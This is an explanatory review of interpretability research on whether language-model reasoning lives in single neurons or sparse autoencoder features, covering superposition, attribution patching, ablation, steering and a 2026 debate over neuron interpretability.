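# Specialised units and distributed reasoning in language models: the evidence from neurons and sparse features

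## Neurons, sparse features and what it means for one to specialise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and nobody assigns a task to any of them. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the parts of the network compute. One of the field's oldest disagreements is whether a single identifiable component performs a task, such as adding two numbers or inferring from a story that somebody is angry, or whether thousands of components each contribute a little, with none doing a job that anyone could name. The answer matters partly because it affects whether a person could find a piece of reasoning inside a model, monitor it or remove it.

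### The transformer layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add their output to it, so that after layer i

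r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

The neurons in dispute are the hidden units of the MLP. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 12,288 of them in each of its 36 layers, which the online *Neuron Persona Library* adds up to 442,368. In most recent models the MLP is "gated", which means that each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe the input vectors as "readers" of the residual stream and the output vector as the "writer". Let x be the residual stream as it enters the MLP. The neuron multiplies x by its gate vector to get a number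 g, and by its other input vector (the "up" vector) to get a number u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

and it adds a × (its output vector) to the residual stream. The output vector stays the same whatever the text. All that one neuron can do, then, is add more or less of a single direction, or subtract it.

The subtraction is new in gated models. Older MLPs often used the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, so their neurons could only be off or positive. Like ReLU, SiLU is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is far below zero, which shuts the neuron off. But u can have either sign. With g = 2 and u = −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its direction. SiLU also dips slightly below zero for moderately negative g, so g = −2 and u = −3 give about +0.7.

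The four possible combinations of signs for g and u can correspond to different behaviour. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the word "again". In 67.7% of cases g was positive and u negative, so the neuron pushed against "again", typically where the next word was an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". Both were negative in 17% of cases, and the strongest of these came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". Looking only at the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed this. Gerstner and Schütze's *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes other neurons, called "depletion" neurons, that remove the direction of their own gate vector from the residual stream.

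Single neurons are worth studying, even though any weighted mixture of them could also be measured, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the layer's coordinates would therefore change what it computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call such coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes concepts more likely to line up with them. The MLP's output, which sums the neurons' contributions, has no such basis. Concepts don't have to line up with neurons, however, and the results were often discouraging when researchers examined neurons one at a time.

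### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The most famous example came from an image model, in which one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) gives an example from a language model, a neuron active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The definition includes "apparently" because an observer may have failed to see what the things have in common.

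Superposition is the best-known explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could hold at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than it needs. The superposition hypothesis is that the network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

A toy case shows how this can work. Two neurons span a plane, and three concepts are assigned directions in it, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. The two neurons can therefore represent any one of the three concepts without error. If two concepts are present at once, each reads as ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few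 are present at any moment. Neither neuron represents just one concept, so both would look polysemantic on inspection. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap.

Superposition is one theory of why neurons are polysemantic, but neurons could also look mixed without it. A network with ten concepts and ten neurons has enough neurons to give each concept its own, yet every neuron could still respond to several concepts if the concepts' directions didn't line up with individual neurons. Some researchers now doubt the theory, at least for neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence from image models, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped to find. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the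 residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) add that people also gave up on neurons because representations appeared to change from one layer to the next and recalling facts appeared to involve a great many neurons at once.

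### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are mixed together across neurons, the obvious move is to unmix them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let x now be any activation vector from the model, for instance the residual stream at one position. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original:

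x̂ = D f + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The list f is longer than x, eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for comparison. Each entry of f is a sparse feature. The matching column of D is that feature's output direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

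The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input. Without it, a dictionary this large could rebuild x perfectly in infinitely many ways, nearly all of them meaningless. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

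In the Transformer Circuits Thread, its series of interpretability papers, Anthropic first demonstrated SAEs on a one-layer model and later reported scaling them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Transcoders are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder takes in an MLP's input and imitates the MLP's computation using the same kind of sparse dictionary.

An SAE's features belong to a second network, and its reconstruction always leaves some error. The training objective also doesn't require the features to be meaningful. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions without any of its entries matching a human concept. In their tests on image models, the usual measures of SAE interpretability did not correlate with one another.

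### Local and distributed coding

Long before language models, neuroscientists debated whether single cells specialise. On the local view, one cell or a handful of cells stands for one thing, such as a "grandmother cell" that fires only for one's grandmother. On the distributed view, the pattern across many cells carries the meaning. Twenty on-off cells can label only twenty things if each cell stands for one, but about a million if each pattern does, and losing one cell from a distributed code need not erase anything. However, a well-known study reported a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe that responded selectively to Jennifer Aniston. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that either kind of code can be optimal for an idealised classifier. Under certain assumptions about the data, each neuron ends up representing one variable if there are exactly as many neurons as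 variables, activations cannot be negative and activity is penalised. If the classifier retains only a compressed mixture of many variables, few of them active at a time, the variables spread across neurons, and a sparse dictionary can recover them. The first result does not carry over directly to current language models, because their gated neurons can have negative activations.

### Four possible answers

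At least four arrangements are possible in language models, so the choice between "local" and "distributed" is too coarse. In an invented example, a model adds two-digit numbers correctly, and someone wants to know where it stores the carry, the 1 that passes from the ones column to the tens in 17 + 25.

A single neuron might handle carrying in addition. It would activate whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, and its output vector would raise the score of the next higher tens digit. With the neuron switched off, the model would answer 32 when the correct answer is 42, and with it forced on, the model would answer 47 to 12 + 25 instead of 37, with nothing else changed in either case.

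A small set of neurons might instead handle carrying, for example nine neurons, one for each final digit of the first number from 1 to 9. Turning off the neuron for 7 would make the model fail on 17 + 25 but not on 18 + 25. The model would lose the ability to carry completely only if all nine were off.

Carrying might instead depend on a large specialised population, such as 3,000 neurons out of 400,000, each of which pushes the answer slightly. Removing any ten of them has no measurable effect, but removing all 3,000 ruins carrying without affecting grammar or geography. Carrying is distributed in this case because it depends on many neurons, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself, but the population is still specialised. The two words aren't opposites, although people often use them that way.

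In the remaining arrangement, the carry is represented by a direction that no unit matches. The direction might be a weighted sum over all 10,000 neurons of a layer, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Zeroing one neuron then shifts the sum by only a hundredth of that neuron's activation, and each neuron also helps represent dates, rhymes and French verbs. Removing enough neurons to erase the carry would therefore damage these other functions too. Subtracting the direction itself can remove the carry while leaving most of them intact.

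Sometimes a function needs a subspace, which combines several directions. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a ring on a plane inside language models. Moving three days later means rotating three sevenths of the way around the ring, and the position along one axis of the plane is not enough to tell all seven days apart.

A direction that changes a model's behaviour in the expected way at one strength may not have the same meaning at other strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steered it towards a different task at each of four strengths.

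The right answer among the four can also depend on the kind of unit. If an SAE happened to contain a feature that points exactly along the carry direction, the carry would have its own sparse feature but no neuron of its own. Two researchers could then correctly report opposite findings about the same model.

### Few units needed, or one job each

The claim that a function needs only a few units is easy to confuse in this debate with the claim that each unit has only one job, but either can be true without the other.

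Fact recall is a real example of a task that uses many units with interpretable roles. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. The invented adder would illustrate the reverse if six neurons handled every carry but each also helped to close brackets and conjugate verbs. Carrying would then need few units, none of them specialised.

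The two claims need different tests. Ablation, which means switching units off to see what breaks, can show how many units a function needs. Counting a unit's jobs requires looking at all the contexts in which that unit matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test separately in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran only the first kind, counting how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. This count doesn't show what the neurons do or whether the same ones are needed on the next token. A model could use a few hundred neurons at a time and still use nearly all of them over a page.

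### What counts as reasoning

In these experiments, "reasoning" covers a mixed collection of tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range, and builds each task from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. An arithmetic pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16. The paper groups arithmetic with logic and understanding computer code as formal reasoning. A physical pair replaces a calm lake with ploughed earth, so sunlight is absorbed instead of reflected. A social pair replaces someone who takes the credit for another person's work with someone who helps with a flat tyre, so the expected feeling changes from anger to gratitude. Grammar serves as the comparison, because few people would call it reasoning when a model makes the verb agree in "the keys are".

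Researchers also often study two-step lookup. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and it can do so without writing "Texas". This hidden middle step attracts researchers because they can look for it inside the network and try to replace it with another state.

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Partway through, they may reflect, going back to recheck an earlier step, often after a word like "wait". The lookup and the prompt pairs test a single prediction, which the model computes in one pass through its layers, whereas reflection spans hundreds of tokens, and the model processes its own earlier text at each one. A neuron that raises the score of "wait" could therefore trigger a long stretch of checking without contributing to the checking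 itself.

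## How a unit is profiled on several measures

A neuron that makes a model write "wait" and a neuron that takes part in the checking that follows could both be active in the same passages. Researchers can't tell them apart with a single score, so they measure each unit in several ways, and the scores make up its profile. A unit can score high on one measure and low on another without either score being wrong, because the measures test different things.

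### Selectivity

Selectivity is the easiest property to measure, since it only takes running the model on two kinds of text and recording activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for sparse features, comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens and kept each feature's highest activation in each piece. Their main score was Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread within each kind of text:

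d = (m₁ − m₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here m₁, s₁ and n₁ are the average, the standard deviation and the number of pieces for the reasoning text, and m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same for the web text. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of reasoning text activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen piece of other text. A useless unit scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Only the order of the activations matters, so a few enormous values can't distort it. The activation frequency ratio ignores strength altogether and compares how often the unit is active at all:

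ratio = (share of reasoning pieces + 0.01) / (share of other pieces + 0.01)

The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite for a unit that is never active on the other text.

Units that rank high on one of these scores tend to rank high on the others. In one layer of Google's open model Gemma-3-4B, the 100 features that Ma and colleagues chose by ROC-AUC also had a large average d of 0.83. But their average ROC-AUC was only 0.667, which means that even for these features, the reasoning text produced the stronger activation two times out of three.

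Entropy extends the idea to more than two categories. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the shares of a unit's total activation that fall on each of n tokens, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

is 0 when a single token accounts for everything and 1 when the activation is evenly spread. The same formula works with tasks in place of tokens, but a low value then means something else. Low entropy across tasks suggests a specialised unit, while low entropy across tokens may just indicate a word detector.

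All of these measures are correlational. Step-by-step solutions differ from web pages in vocabulary, layout and subject matter as well as in reasoning, so a feature that responds to the word "wait" can separate the two fairly well. Selectivity also doesn't establish that a unit affects the model's output, because a neuron could be active on every piece of reasoning and still write to a direction that no later layer uses.

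### Attribution

To find out whether a unit affects the answer, researchers can run the model on two prompts with different right answers, copy the unit's activation from one run into the other, and see how much the output moves. This is activation patching. It needs a separate run for every unit, which is expensive with hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

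attribution = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the altered prompt, and L is a measure of the output, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes for small changes in a, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every unit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends gradients as a quick way to rank candidates before testing them directly.

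The formula assumes that L changes linearly with a neuron's activation, so its estimate can be badly wrong when L doesn't. Suppose L rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing the original activation with the altered one would lower L by 1, but the formula gives the neuron an attribution of zero because the gradient at 3 is zero.

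Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is ⅓, and ⅓ × (−3) gives the correct answer of −1. In practice, the average is estimated from a few points. Five evenly spaced points starting at 0 would give −1.2. Li and Subramani used five points in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and Arora and colleagues used ten.

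RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's output unchanged but replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones when computing gradients. In the SiLU function, for instance, it treats the factor 1/(1 + e^(−g)) as a constant. This matters most near g = −1.28, where SiLU reaches its minimum and the ordinary gradient is zero even though SiLU's value is −0.28. RelP instead uses a slope of 0.22, the slope of the line from the origin to that point. It also holds attention patterns and normalisation factors constant. Where the neuron multiplies SiLU(g) by u, RelP halves the gradient passed back to each, because otherwise the same product would count twice. Arora and colleagues used RelP to trace circuits of neurons.

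Li and Subramani ran both integrated gradients and RelP on the same tasks. Of the neurons that either method selected for a task, both selected only about 16%. Some of this difference may come from the set-up, since they took the RelP gradients on the altered prompt and the integrated gradients at points between the original and altered prompts. Still, a list of "the neurons for addition" depends a good deal on how it was made.

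Gradient estimates can also fail for sparse features because some SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features at each position. A feature just below the cutoff can jump from zero to a sizeable activation after a tiny change elsewhere, and a gradient calculated beforehand doesn't capture the jump. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. This changed the set of active features in the SAE one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair of SAEs, the usual gradient method predicted the changes in activation with a median relative error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and a prediction of no change scores 1. Li cut the error to 0.121 by adding the predicted change to every feature's score and choosing the top k again.

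But when Li wrote the predicted features back into the model, the corrected version predicted the effect on subject-verb agreement less accurately than the usual one. A gradient can therefore be badly wrong about which features will be active and still predict the model's output better than the corrected version does.

### Two invented neurons

Neurons A and B are made-up examples that show how a neuron can score high on selectivity and low on attribution, or the reverse. Selectivity compares a neuron's activity on reasoning text with its activity on web text. Attribution is calculated from two versions of an arithmetic problem and measures how much the neuron pushes the model towards one answer over the other.

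| | Cohen's d | Activation difference | Gradient | Attribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

A ranks higher than B by selectivity. If A's activations follow a bell curve on both kinds of text, a d of 1.2 means that A is more active on a random sample of reasoning text than on a random sample of the other text about 80% of the time. For B, the figure is about 53%, where 50% would be chance. B ranks higher by attribution because its estimated effect is more than twenty times as large as A's.

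Neuron A might respond to phrases like "let's see", which are common in worked solutions but have almost no influence on the sum. Neuron B might respond to quantities in any context, including recipes, football scores and mathematics, which would explain why it looks so unselective. Someone who kept only the most selective neurons would discard B, switch off A and see no change. They might then conclude that arithmetic is distributed, although the experiment would have shown only that A doesn't matter.

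### Ablation and backup units

Ablation measures a unit's effect directly instead of estimating it. The effect is L with the unit's activation replaced, minus L in the normal run. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on the altered prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.5 on the prompt in question, 2 on average and 1 on the altered prompt. Zero ablation removes all 2.5, including whatever the neuron contributes to every text. Mean ablation lowers the activation by 0.5, removing only what is unusual about this prompt. Counterfactual ablation lowers it by 1.5, removing only what differs between the two versions of the problem.

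Zero isn't a special value for most parts of a model, so zero ablation can push the network into a state it never normally enters. Mean and counterfactual ablation keep the network closer to its normal state, but they can miss a neuron that the task needs at a steady level. The choice of method doesn't always change the result. Li and Subramani selected neurons in two ways and found that the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.80 for one selection and 0.86 for the other. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation for their prompt pairs and got similar results with zero and mean ablation.

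Removing enough units of any sort will damage a model, so an ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani compare the proposed units with a random set of the same size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the proposed units) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% right, 85% without the random units and 40% without the proposed ones, necessity is 0.5. This test is fairly lenient, because units that every task needs would pass it, such as those that track where a sentence began.

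Ablation can also miss units that matter, because other units may compensate for their removal. Suppose that a third invented neuron, C, is inactive while B is active but has nearly the same effect as B when B is off. Removing B takes away 0.45 logits, but C then adds 0.40, so the measured loss is only 0.05. Removing C alone changes nothing, and the researcher has to remove both to measure the full loss of 0.45. The gradient doesn't reveal C either, because the researcher computes it while C is inactive.

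Testing every combination of units is impractical, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for sets of units with a large joint effect. In GPT-2 medium, an old and small model, this method selected different MLP units than ranking each unit individually did.

### Faithfulness and completeness

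Necessity shows that the model fails without certain units. Whether those units are enough is a separate matter, and to test it researchers keep the proposed circuit running and ablate everything else. Arora and colleagues set the ablated units to their averages and use two scores. With m standing for the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer,

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

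completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that all the candidate units are at their averages. Suppose the whole model favours the right answer by 4 logits and the fully ablated one by 0.5. If the circuit alone reaches 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit still manages 1.2, completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. The name is confusing, because a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

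Together, the two scores can reveal backups. If a circuit's faithfulness is near 1 and its completeness is well above 0, the circuit is enough for the task, but the rest of the model can also do part of it.

"Enough" has a narrow meaning here. If the candidates are all MLP neurons, attention still works, and a circuit of 200 neurons may rely on it heavily. When every prompt has the same template, the average activations also encode that template, so the circuit only has to supply what varies between prompts. A circuit that looks sufficient on such prompts could be far from sufficient on ordinary text.

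### Steering

Steering pushes a unit up or down to see whether the output changes as its supposed role predicts. One method multiplies the activation by a constant α, where 0 switches the unit off, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses it. This does nothing to a unit that is inactive on the prompt. The other method adds the unit's output direction to the residual stream whether or not the unit was active. Ma and colleagues used

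x′ = x + γ × f_max × w

where w is the feature's output direction, f_max is the highest activation they recorded on reasoning text, and γ is the strength. At γ = 2, the push is twice as large as the feature's record.

Such a large push may produce behaviour that the unit never causes on its own. A milder push can also mislead. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that only promotes the word "wait" can be effective for inducing reflection without representing any of it. A push that fails to change behaviour isn't conclusive either, since the unit may need others to be active at the same time.

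### Overlap between tasks

A specialised unit should matter for one function and little for others, so its profile needs more than one task. A common approach is to list the top units for each task by attribution and compare the lists with the Jaccard index:

J = number of units on both lists / number of units on at least one list

Two lists of 100 units that share 50 have a Jaccard index (J) of 50/150, or 0.33, which is lower than people tend to expect. The J expected by chance rises with the share of all units in each list. It is about 0.0005 if each list is a random 0.1% of units, and about 0.05 if each is a random 10%. A J of 0.05 is therefore about 100 times the chance value in the first case but no higher than chance in the second. Han and colleagues used the top 0.1% of units to compare 46 tasks, and repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.05% to 5%.

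Ranking units for a task always produces a top 0.1%, even if the model can't do the task. The lists for different tasks may also overlap because the prompts use similar words. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which fails their reasoning tasks, and checked separately for similarity of meaning.

Ablation gives a more direct measure of breadth. Li and Subramani define a specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when its own units are ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's units are ablated instead. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's units does about as much damage on average. This is a stricter test than the random control because the comparison units all matter for some task.

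### Inserted words and paraphrase

A feature that tracks reasoning should not activate just because a few stray words are present, and it should stay active when the reasoning is reworded. Ma and colleagues tested both. For the first test, they inserted a feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text, usually three at a time, and computed Cohen's d for the feature's activation with and without the insertions. They labelled a feature token-driven at 0.8 or above, partially token-driven from 0.5, weakly token-driven from 0.2, and context-dependent below that, with additional requirements for statistical significance. Many supposed reasoning features were token-driven to some degree.

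For features that passed, a language model looked for two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that raised the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the original samples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that left the feature below 5% of that activation. The search ended after three of each kind or ten rounds.

These tests are demanding, and failing them doesn't settle what a feature does. A feature that responds to an isolated "therefore" could also respond to deduction, and Ma and colleagues accept that such mixed features may exist. They also classified each feature by the strongest effect among several insertion methods, which makes the token-driven label more likely. Because they deliberately searched for extreme cases, their results show that counterexamples exist but not how often they occur in normal text.

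### Written descriptions

Researchers also want a plain-language description of what a unit responds to. In the usual automated method, a language model reads examples on which the unit is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on new text, and the description's score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Each neuron description that Arora and colleagues relied on was the highest-scoring of 20 candidates.

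Sparse features have generally scored higher than neurons on tests of interpretability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, using Claude 3 Opus to explain each one and predict its activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. Manual inspection of 50 of each gave the same impression, as the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) attributes the preference for learned features largely to scores like these.

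There are two reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. First, random neurons may not be representative of the ones that matter for a given task. Second, some learned features are nearly equivalent to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identifies a class of transcoder features whose input direction, output direction and activations all track a single neuron.

A good description also doesn't show that the unit has any effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this with a hierarchy from causal inference. The lowest level is association, such as a feature being active when the model refuses a request. The next is intervention, such as ablating the feature and finding that refusals become rarer across a set of prompts. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether one particular prompt would have led to a refusal had the feature been active.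 Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

Selectivity and description scores measure associations, whereas ablation and steering test the effects of interventions, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of measure to agree. Joshi and colleagues add that description scores can also be high for random structure, so they are weak evidence even that a unit corresponds to the concept in its description.

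### Choices that change the verdict

The choice of contrast can determine which neurons are identified. Han and colleagues compare 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. Both sums carry a 1, so a neuron that detects the carry would have the same activation on both and an attribution of zero. Changing the second problem to 86 + 13 would reveal that neuron, because 6 + 3 doesn't carry. Li and Subramani pair each sum with a random other sum, which varies the carry along with other properties of the sum.

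The multiple-choice science questions raise a more serious version of the problem. The altered prompt has the same question and options in a different order, so the correct letter changes but the scientific knowledge needed to answer stays the same. This contrast is well suited to finding neurons that help select a letter, but much less suited to finding neurons that encode scientific knowledge, such as why metals conduct heat.

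Some analyses have no altered prompt and measure each activation against zero. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every prompt and a gradient of 0.1 then gets an attribution of 0.5, whereas it would get 0 if measured against an altered prompt.

Token position matters because a neuron has a separate activation at every token. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two different parts of a circuit. Li and Subramani sum the attributions over all positions, so a neuron that pushes the answer up by 0.4 at one word and down by 0.4 at another would score zero. Taking the maximum, as Ma and colleagues do for selectivity, avoids this cancellation but does not distinguish a feature that is active once from one that is active throughout.

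Profiling also requires a threshold for a "top" unit. Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, has 239,616 neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 240 of them and the top 10% is about 24,000. The longer list will probably include many neurons with tiny attributions, whose exact order is mostly noise.

### Neurons and sparse features on the same measures

Li and Subramani's study is useful partly because it runs the same tests on neurons and sparse features. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Two of its six tasks are clearly reasoning tasks: adding two-digit numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The other four are the two sets of science questions, a question about the colour of an object in a passage, and a sentence completion that requires choosing the right name from two.

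For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers listed the top 10% of units by attribution. They then measured reuse, the average share of an example's units that also appear in at least half of the other examples' lists. They repeated this with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and tested the effects of ablation on 200 new examples.

Neurons were specific but inconsistent. Their median reuse was 3.9% with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP, compared with 88.6% and 78.4% for heads and blocks. In a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, that is about 900 widely recurring neurons out of an example's 24,000. Those 900 still had a necessity of about 51 percentage points. The specificity gap for neurons was 29.4 points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. For heads and blocks it was only 0.7 and 5.4, so removing one task's blocks hurt other tasks about as much as that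 task.

Low reuse could come from an orderly mechanism as well as a disorderly one. Each of the nine invented carry neurons, for example, would matter in at most roughly a ninth of the examples, so none would appear in half of them and reuse would be zero. Neuron reuse stayed far below that of heads and blocks at every list length from 1% to 30%, so the long tail of weak neurons can't fully explain the low reuse.

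Li and Subramani repeated the tests with sparse features on Gemma-2-2B, which has public SAEs. The features were slightly more consistent than neurons on five of the six tasks, but still far less consistent than heads and blocks. They matched neurons in necessity on every task. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Replacing neurons with sparse features changed the profile very little, despite the features' better record on written descriptions.

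The result for logic is harder to interpret. Necessity was low for both neurons and whole components, which could mean that the work is widely distributed or that backups took over. But four of the five models got only 57% to 72% of these true-or-false problems right, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. The paper also cautions that none of the tasks requires several steps or a long written answer, and that larger models might behave differently. The comparison with sparse features used only one model.

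## How many neurons a model needs and how many jobs each one has

Sparse features did hardly better than neurons in Li and Subramani's tests. That would have surprised most interpretability researchers a few years earlier, when they had largely stopped studying language models one neuron at a time. In October and November 2026, Cammarata and several colleagues at the company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Within weeks, other researchers published criticisms and measurements of their own. The dispute is about how many neurons a model needs at any moment and how many jobs each neuron has.

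### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Two projects in 2023 found most neurons hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. According to Cammarata, a 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures depend partly on the tools of the time, and a one-layer model may be unrepresentative because its only layer has to do work that larger models divide among dozens of layers.

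*Scaling Monosemanticity* gave better evidence in 2024 because it compared neurons with an alternative inside a commercial model. It applied three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Most features were not copies of individual neurons. For 82% of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activation, and at a correlation of 0.3, one quantity accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other.

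The comparison shows that most of these features were not neurons under another name. It doesn't show that the neurons were mixed, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of many neurons. If n independent neurons contribute equally to a feature, each one's correlation with the feature is

r = 1/√n

which is already down to 0.29 when n is 12. Imagine a feature for San Francisco that depends on 12 neurons, one for the city's bridges, one for its fog, one for its baseball team and so on. Every neuron would have a clear job, and yet none would reach a correlation of 0.3 with the feature.

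### Cammarata's estimate

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Its best-known estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these have also grown minor offshoots. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

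A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Counting the signs separately makes sense for gated neurons because they can subtract their output vector as well as add it. It also makes the test easier to pass. A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative would count as two clean poles, whereas a count of whole neurons would treat it as one neuron with two jobs.

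The offshoots are central to the argument. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata calls the process recursive generalization and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. If superposition were the cause, the things that share a neuron would be unrelated, and an observer could learn almost nothing from the grouping.

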